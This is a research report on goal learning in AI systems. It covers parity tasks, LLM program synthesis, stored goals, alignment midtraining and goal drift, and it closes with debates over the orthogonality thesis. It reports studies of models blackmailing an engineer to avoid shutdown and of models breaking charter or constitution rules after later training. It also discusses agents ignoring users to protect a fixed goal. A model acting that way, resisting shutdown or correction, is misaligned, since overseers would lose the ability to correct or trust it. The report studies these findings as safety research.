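| GPT-5-Thinking writing programs, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80.6 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro writing programs, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68.1 | 50.3 |

In ten of the thirteen tasks, GPT-5-Thinking with tools found a program that was right on every test input. On the 10-bit parity task, it wrote the examples as a system of linear equations and solved for the relevant bits. One hundred random equations often leave two or four subsets of bits that fit, but the true one is easy to pick out because it has ten bits and the others typically have about fifty. Without tools, the model would have had to carry out hundreds of thousands of bit operations in its own reasoning.

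An agent that can run code can still fail if it uses the code for the wrong kind of search. Singhal and colleagues also tested GPT-5-Thinking in two general systems for automated machine learning, MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML. Both write and run code too, but they return trained predictors instead of explicit rules. They scored 50.1% and 49.2% on the 10-bit parity. An agent that uses its tools to train another network on the examples still faces the SQ barrier.

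How many examples does such a search need? Singhal and colleagues restate a classical bound for a learner that tries all programs in order of length and returns the first one that fits m noiseless examples. If a correct program of length L exists, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (L · ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)) / m

where |Σ| is the number of symbols in the programming language. The bound comes from counting. A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm), and there are at most |Σ|^L programs of length L. A parity program takes about 100 characters from an alphabet of 128, so about 5,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 10% with 99% confidence. The number depends on the length of the program and not on whether it computes a parity.

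Trying every program is impossible, since there are about 10^211 strings of this length. The bound also doesn't explain success with 200 examples, because it exceeds 1 when m = 200. LLM-PV uses the held-out examples to test at most five candidates. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs would pass all 100 held-out examples about once in 38,000 tries.

The crucial quantity is therefore the proposal mass p, the probability that a program the model proposes after seeing the training examples has a sufficiently small error. With k independent proposals, the chance that at least one is good is

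1 − (1 − p)^k

With five proposals, this probability is 97% if p is one half and 5% if p is 1%. In the second case, reaching 95% would take 299 proposals. The search takes on the order of 1/p proposals instead of |Σ|^L, so the method succeeds when pretraining has made the right kind of program likely.

SHA-256 parity shows how small p can be for a rule with a short description. Python has a built-in SHA-256 function, so the correct program takes only a line or two, and testing it on the held-out examples would confirm it immediately. But nothing in the examples points to SHA-256 over any other way of scrambling bits, and no method did noticeably better than chance. The highest score, 54%, came from a model predicting labels for only 100 test inputs, so the four-point difference is well within random variation. If a user told the model to compute the parity of the SHA-256 output, it could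 probably write the program easily.

The task with the number 47 is a milder case. Adding 47 lengthens a primality program by a few characters, but accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. With five other wordings of the prompt, it was between 78% and 87%. A correct program would score 100%, so the model evidently missed the exact rule. The tasks are also familiar benchmarks with noiseless labels, and the model learns from the prompt that a concise program exists. Singhal and colleagues expect p to fall as the correct program gets longer or less like what the model saw in pretraining, and they leave it to future work to determine when p is large enough.

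An agent can also use gradients to search for a description while keeping its interpreter fixed. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict a short program in a learned language and another to execute it. For a new task, the system improves the program by gradient descent without changing the networks' weights. In one test, the system trained on shifting sequences by up to five places and then had to infer larger shifts from examples. A model that inferred the shift directly from examples in its input got none of these right. The system's initial programs also failed, and it succeeded only after searching for better ones. This search works when a partly correct program explains the examples better than an entirely wrong one. For a dense parity, a program with one wrong bit does no better than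 chance, so gradient descent would have no useful signal for improving it.

### Goals that people can show but not state

People often recognize what they want without being able to describe it. Someone may know which of two chairs is more comfortable, or which draft of a letter has the right tone, but have no rule for either judgment. An agent then has to learn the goal from examples, ratings or comparisons. Developers often use such feedback to train a reward model, a network that predicts people's judgments, and then train the agent to act in ways the model scores highly.

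SQ bounds can apply to the reward model, since gradient descent has to fit it to a target that nobody has stated. They imply that learning is hard only if many candidate goals fit what the developers know, and almost every wrong candidate agrees with the true goal no more often than chance. Most tastes do not seem to have this structure, because features that matter together usually also have some effect separately, which gives gradient descent a correlation to amplify. For example, improving a chair's backrest usually makes it a little more comfortable even if the seat is still hard, and people can notice the improvement.

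Ordinary data support this view to some extent. Singhal and colleagues also tried five standard datasets, covering subjects such as income, diabetes and chess positions, with 100 training and 100 validation examples each. They rescaled the inputs so that a language model could not recognize the data. The best method on each dataset was between 72% and 94% accurate. It was usually a conventional one, and LLM-PV came first on only one dataset. None of these datasets records a person's taste, but the results suggest that targets from outside computer science tend to contain patterns that simple methods can find.

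There is also a more general reason to doubt that unstated human goals resemble dense parities. A person who can tell whether an even number of thirty particular lights are on has to count them, and so can usually say which lights they counted. Judgments that people cannot explain mostly come from experience or innate tendencies, so learning or evolution has already produced them without a written rule. Gradient descent may still fail to learn them from a few thousand ratings, because the person may have had decades of experience or a brain that evolution had prepared for the task.

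Ambiguity is probably a more common obstacle. Suppose lights 7 and 8 were always on or off together in the training data. Then s₇ and s₈ appear in the equations only as the sum s₇ + s₈. The agent can find out whether exactly one of the two lights is on the list but not which one. Neither unlimited computing power nor a million more examples of the same kind would help. LLM-PV's held-out examples would not reveal the problem either, because they come from the same source. The two possible lists lead to different behavior only when one of the lights is on without the other.

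The same thing happens if a user approves fifty holiday photos that all show both friends and sunshine. The agent cannot tell whether the user cares about the friends, the weather or both. A learning method still has to choose, perhaps by taking the shortest description or the one most people would mean. Macfarlane and colleagues note that most methods for inferring programs from examples face this problem. Their system reduces the risk of a bad choice by building every program from a small set of reusable parts, but it can still choose the wrong program.

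More data of the same kind, better algorithms and new situations help with different problems. If the examples determine the goal but gradient descent misses it, the agent can try a different algorithm, such as elimination. If the examples are noisy and the goal behaves like a dense parity over thousands of features, no known algorithm is fast enough. If several goals fit every example, the agent needs to see cases that distinguish those goals.

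An agent that can ask questions can create such cases. For the hundred lights, it could ask the user about patterns with a single lit light, just as it could test an undocumented tool one switch at a time. Repeating questions also overcomes noise if the errors are independent. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the agent asks about each light fifteen times and takes the majority answer, it finds the whole list with 99.7% probability after 1,500 questions. LPN's hardness does not rule this out, because that hardness applies to learners that receive random examples. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) limits its LPN-based hardness result to learners that receive only samples.

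People do not fit this calculation's assumptions well. Few would answer 1,500 questions about lights, and someone who misjudges a case once may well misjudge it every time, so repeating the question does not correct the error. If the goal exists only in the person's reactions, it may be unclear whether a consistent reaction is an error. The agent can also show the user a written description of its best guess at the goal, with a few cases where the next-best guess would lead to different behavior. Someone who could not have written the description may still be able to tell whether it is right.

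## Following a goal and holding one

An agent with a good interpreter can act on its written guess at the goal once a user has confirmed it. One can still object that the agent doesn't have this goal. On this view, its goal is to follow instructions, and it counts the lights on a list only because the current instruction tells it to.

An agent that merely follows a goal responds differently to a changed prompt than one that holds the goal. If the user replaces the list, the agent immediately starts counting the new lights and does nothing to protect the old list. An agent that cared about the old list for its own sake would have a reason to ignore the change, since the new presses are often wrong by its own standard. Similarly, someone who makes paperclips for an alien's money stops when the payments stop. If the objection is right, training an interpreter produces an agent whose one goal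 is to follow instructions, no matter how many descriptions it can act on.

### Three senses of having a goal

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what it means to have a goal with description d. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Following:** the agent acts on d when the prompt contains d.
- **Holding:** the agent pursues d across situations without being told to.
- **Encoding:** the agent's weights contain d in a form it can use, for example to recite d or answer questions about it.

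An agent can encode a goal without holding it, as when a historian explains a medieval king's ambitions in detail without sharing them. It can also hold a goal without encoding it. A spider reliably catches flies, but its nervous system presumably contains no description of that aim.

SQ hardness affects them differently. It doesn't prevent an agent from following a dense parity once training has produced the interpreter I.

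An agent that holds the goal has to compute the same parity without a list in the prompt, so its behavior is a function h(x) of the situation x alone. If developers train h only on patterns of lights and correct presses, they face the original problem of finding a secret parity. The lower bounds apply to that way of finding h. They do not rule out that some weights compute h, or that training on other data could reach them.

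Encoding the list is easy by comparison. If the training text states which lights count, a learner can check each light with one query and recover the whole list in a hundred queries, even with a large tolerance.

### A stored description

This suggests a reply to the objection. A network could store a description d* in its weights and pass it to its own interpreter, so that

h(x) = I(d*, x)

When the agent sees the lights, it would recognize that its stored goal applies, recall the list, and act as if a user had just supplied it. A model that reasons in writing could begin by writing out the list. Besides the interpreter I, training has to produce this habit of recalling and acting on a stored goal, but the same habit would work for any goal. Training also has to supply the list itself, which takes about 200 bits for thirty positions, but it doesn't have to overcome the difficulty of learning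 the parity from examples.

Developers can also store the description outside the network, in a program that adds it to every prompt. The network then only follows d, while the network and program together pursue d without anyone repeating it. Armstrong describes a similar design with an employer part and an employee part, and a harsher version in which one part threatens the other. He conjectures that if the threatened part is anything like a human, it will soon adopt the task as its own motivation, and the designer can then remove the threat.

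Someone who makes the original objection might call a stored description a standing order, but the test with the changed prompt still applies. If the agent drops d* as soon as a user asks for something else, d* is a default. If it keeps pursuing d* when users object and when doing so requires sacrifices, it behaves much more like someone who cares about the goal. Training therefore has to determine the stored description's priority as well as its content.

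### Text and reward as training signals

A simple model shows why text is so much better than reward for storing the list. Suppose the network has one adjustable score for each of the hundred lights, which determines the probability that the network puts that light on its list. Each probability starts at one half.

First, the network is trained to predict a text that states the list. The loss for each light is −log(probability of the correct entry), and its gradient with respect to that light's score has size 1/2. The gradient points in the right direction whatever the other ninety-nine scores are, so training can correct each entry separately.

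Suppose the agent draws its list from the same probabilities but learns only from rewards for correct presses. Its expected reward is again 1/2 + P/2, where P is now the product of the hundred probabilities of correct entries and starts at 2^−100. Improving one score raises the expected reward at a rate of P/4, or about 2 × 10^−31. The gradient from the text is about 10^30 times as large. A reward for the right outcome doesn't indicate which entry to store, because an entry affects the reward only if all the others are right.

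However, the gradient from the text only makes the network better at predicting the text. It doesn't directly train the network to press the recommended button.

Reward also works much better for goals that an agent can partly achieve. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved models on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behavior. The improvements extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. A trait such as honesty matters in many separate situations, so a model can earn more reward by becoming slightly more honest.

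Training on choices can lead a model to describe its own goal. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to take risky options could report that they were risky. The rule in this experiment was easy to learn from the choices.

### Replacing a prompt with a gradient step

If a held goal is a stored prompt, then training on a text should have much the same effect as putting that text in the prompt. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, tested this with a Llama model of about a billion weights. They trained the model on a passage for one gradient step, then tested it without the passage in its prompt. The model had to either answer questions about a short passage (the SQuAD dataset) or continue a text after training on an earlier part of it (WikiText).

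They also tried to improve the starting weights through meta-training. This procedure repeatedly takes a gradient step on a passage, measures how well the resulting model answers, and adjusts the starting weights to help the network learn more from the next passage. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Condition | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 87.7 | 43.0 |
| One ordinary gradient step | 47.3 | 29.1 |
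| One step after meta-training all weights | 58.6 | 37.2 |
| One step after meta-training a small add-on | 72.0 | 38.3 |

In the last row, both the meta-training and the step changed only a small set of added weights. This recovered about 61% of the gap between an ordinary step and a prompt for SQuAD, and 66% for WikiText. These figures come from meta-training on correct answers, but using the model's own prompted answers as targets gave very similar results.

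Prompting was still better on both datasets, but the difference depends partly on the starting weights, and training can reduce it. The model also had more trouble when the question reversed the order of the stored sentence. After a training step on a sentence like "Evan Armstrong is the first person to visit Mars", it named the first person on Mars less reliably than when the training sentence had put the description first. A stored goal is useful only if the agent recalls it when the situation calls for it, so an agent that can recite its list might still fail to use it.

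Zhang and colleagues tested facts rather than goals, and only a single step. Longer training on descriptions of behavior is a more direct test.

### Reading about a behavior and then showing it

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, and the test prompts did not mention German.

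When the training data repeated each description verbatim, GPT-3 almost never performed the chatbots' tasks correctly. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it could often respond as the chatbot named in the prompt. It had partial success when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, which required combining two stored facts. Larger models did better. The network evidently had to be trained on many versions of a description before it could do more than repeat the original sentence.

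These prompts still told the model whom to imitate. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, separated encoding from holding more clearly. They trained two models, with 9 and 20 billion weights, on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unusual behaviors, such as loving owls and loving acacia trees. After this training, the models did not express the love of acacias at all.

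Hahm and colleagues then trained the models on 1,000 answers that named the owl as a favorite animal. The models began to favor acacias too, although none of these answers mentioned trees. Across three characters and both models, the behavior missing from the second stage appeared in 23% to 93% of responses. It did not appear in models trained only on the answers, without the documents. Instructions to show one behavior also brought out the other in 45% to 56% of responses. In the smaller model, training on a similar behavior that did not belong to the character, such as a love of cats, brought out the other behavior at most 10% of the time.

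Training on the documents had therefore stored a usable description of the character's goal in the weights, but the models did not act on it until something made them take on the character's role.

Descriptions in separate documents can also combine to affect a model's behavior. In one experiment, some documents linked explaining science in the style of a rubber duck to discouraging human friendships, and others linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. After training on rubber-duck explanations alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses to the relevant questions. A developer who checked each document separately would have missed the connection, because no single document linked rubber ducks to whisky.

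Training a model to store a description takes far more text than the description itself contains. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports that models could recall one or two new facts well once they had trained on about a million tokens, and its experiments typically used two million to be safe. A million tokens is 50,000 times the length of a goal stated in a twenty-token sentence. The training documents are easy to produce because a language model can write them automatically. They mostly restate the same content in different ways, so there is no obvious reason why a list of lights should need more tokens when its parity is hard to learn from examples. This is still a prediction, because none of these experiments stored a dense parity.

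### From a character to the model itself

Developers want a model to treat a description as its own character and act on it without being prompted to. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI behavior. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effect shrank after post-training but did not disappear.

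In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values the company wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the documents and stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

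A model can know what its character values and still apply those values unevenly. Kutasov and colleagues were concerned that models might memorize the constitution without adopting it. Their experimental models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, also misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

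OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, OpenAI researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. The documents affected answers to questions close to their subject matter. But after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, models trained on documents about aligned AIs behaved much like models trained on documents about misaligned ones on most chat tests and on average across the agentic tests.

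The two companies' results are compatible because their methods differed. OpenAI used one collection of fictional scenarios and left out safety training, whereas Anthropic used documents that explained Claude's values, which Claude's later training supported. Together, the results suggest that documents can lead a model to hold a goal if later training also supports it, but that documents alone do so unreliably.

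### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal someone assigned it. An agent that follows a goal in its prompt may drift as other text accumulates or the instruction drops out of the context window. A goal in the weights doesn't depend on the length of the conversation, but further training can change it.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured the effect of further training in a fictional shipping business, where a model assigns crews to trading runs. The model can either follow a charter, which sets out rules for a fair choice, or pick the cheapest crew to maximize profit. They trained one version of a 110-billion-weight model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit.

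Both versions then trained on the same 8,192 assignments. The two motives always led to the same choice in these assignments, so, as with lights 7 and 8, the examples could not show which motive was right. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximized profit 92% of the time, so the documents had determined which motive each version mostly followed.

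The effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favored the opposite motive. These few dozen pages of examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining. The charter version now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version maximized profit only 46% of the time.

In conversation, the charter version could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Without the contrary examples, it had kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive, but with them it gave up the charter more and more often as the price rose. The model therefore still encoded the charter's description but no longer held the charter as a goal.

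Later training weakened the charter's influence in other ways. The documents made a smaller model that answered without reasoning 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter after supervised training on ambiguous assignments, but only 8 points more likely after reinforcement learning on them. When the model reasoned, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

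Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples were also harder to teach. The documents raised the large model's compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%, and the gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of these rules with general descriptions. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) likewise found that models trained to follow a constitution still learned to break its rules when later rewards favored doing so.

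SQ hardness does not explain this kind of drift, because choosing the cheapest crew is an easy rule to learn from a few clear examples. Outcome training would have great difficulty moving an agent from one dense parity to another secret one, because it would have no usable gradient toward the new parity. It could still weaken the agent's old goal or replace it with a simpler one that earned some reward.

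### The dispute over the orthogonality thesis

Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis can hold even if an existing agent's goals cannot change freely. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for AI systems that people build. *Incompleteness* means that there are some goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. *Convergence* means that all such systems would end up with one of a small set of goals. He considers convergence very unlikely, partly because designers would try to prevent it, but grants that his argument against incompleteness is weaker.

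The thesis is about final goals, so it requires an agent that holds a goal. Showing that one model can follow many instructions is not enough. Armstrong's composite designs meet this requirement by combining a part that follows instructions with a part that keeps the goal fixed. SQ hardness could at most support a limited form of incompleteness, in which developers who train only on outcomes cannot reach certain goals. It gives no reason to expect convergence on any particular goal.

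Armstrong also appeals to AIXI, an idealized agent that would need enormous computing resources. AIXI pursues whatever utility function it is given, so the thesis looks trivially true in this setting. Bennett, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, uses AIXI to argue the opposite. A universal Turing machine interprets AIXI's programs, and changing that machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly. Bennett treats the machine as a form of embodiment and concludes that intelligence is not independent of it.

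The point about interpretation also applies to goals stored as text. If further training changes what the network means by "paperclip", then I(d*, x) changes even if d* stays the same. A description is a goal only in combination with an interpreter. A designer who understands the interpreter may still be able to choose a description for a given goal. This dependence on the interpreter counts more against treating intelligence and goals as fully separate parts than against the existence of agents with unusual goals.

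Another objection is that the existence claim is too weak to support predictions. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that even if no law forces intelligent agents to share motives, the superintelligent systems people actually build could still have strongly correlated motives. That much is right, since showing that a network could hold any describable goal does not show that developers will give it an arbitrary one.

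*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) starts from the extra computation needed to keep goals and abilities separate. An agent with a model of the world, a planner, and a replaceable goal is flexible, but planning from scratch at every step takes a great deal of computation. Many reinforcement learning systems instead learn directly which actions to take for one reward. They are more efficient because they can ignore anything irrelevant to that reward, but the behavior they learn may be useless if the reward changes.

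A revised version of *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, the possibility of building an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, the ability of one agent to switch between arbitrary goals. Its argument concerns only orthogonality at runtime. In this report's terms, the argument is about following a goal, and the "expensive" part is training and running the interpreter.

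A specialized agent may well need fewer resources for a single simple goal, but a general agent can be worth the extra resources for many parities, or even one dense secret parity. In a comment on the essay, a reader adds that large pretrained models have a limited form of this flexibility, because they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that we should not expect an agent that improves itself and competes with others to keep holding a goal as narrow as making paperclips, even though a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. The agent would have to keep the concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable. It would also have to compete with agents that valued intelligence and flexibility for their own sake.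 The essay predicts that the winners of this competition will increasingly pursue greater intelligence, which need not be good for humans.

This is a different claim from Yudkowsky's strong thesis, which concerns how hard it is to design an agent with a given goal, not which agents win a competition. Someone can accept his thesis and still expect most narrow goals to disappear under selection. Refuting the thesis would require showing that keeping a narrow goal has unavoidable drawbacks even for a well-designed agent with no rivals.

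The essay acknowledges that an agent might gain decisive control before selection had much effect, and then lock in its goal. It replies that staying in control would require more intelligence. But an agent can seek intelligence as a means of protecting a paperclip factory. The essay also names evidence that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.

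Baines and colleagues found that a small amount of training displaced a motive that documents had instilled, which supports part of the essay's argument. Their results do not support the essay's prediction about the direction of such a change. The same 2% of contrary examples could push one model away from the charter and another away from profit, and neither change involved a preference for greater intelligence.
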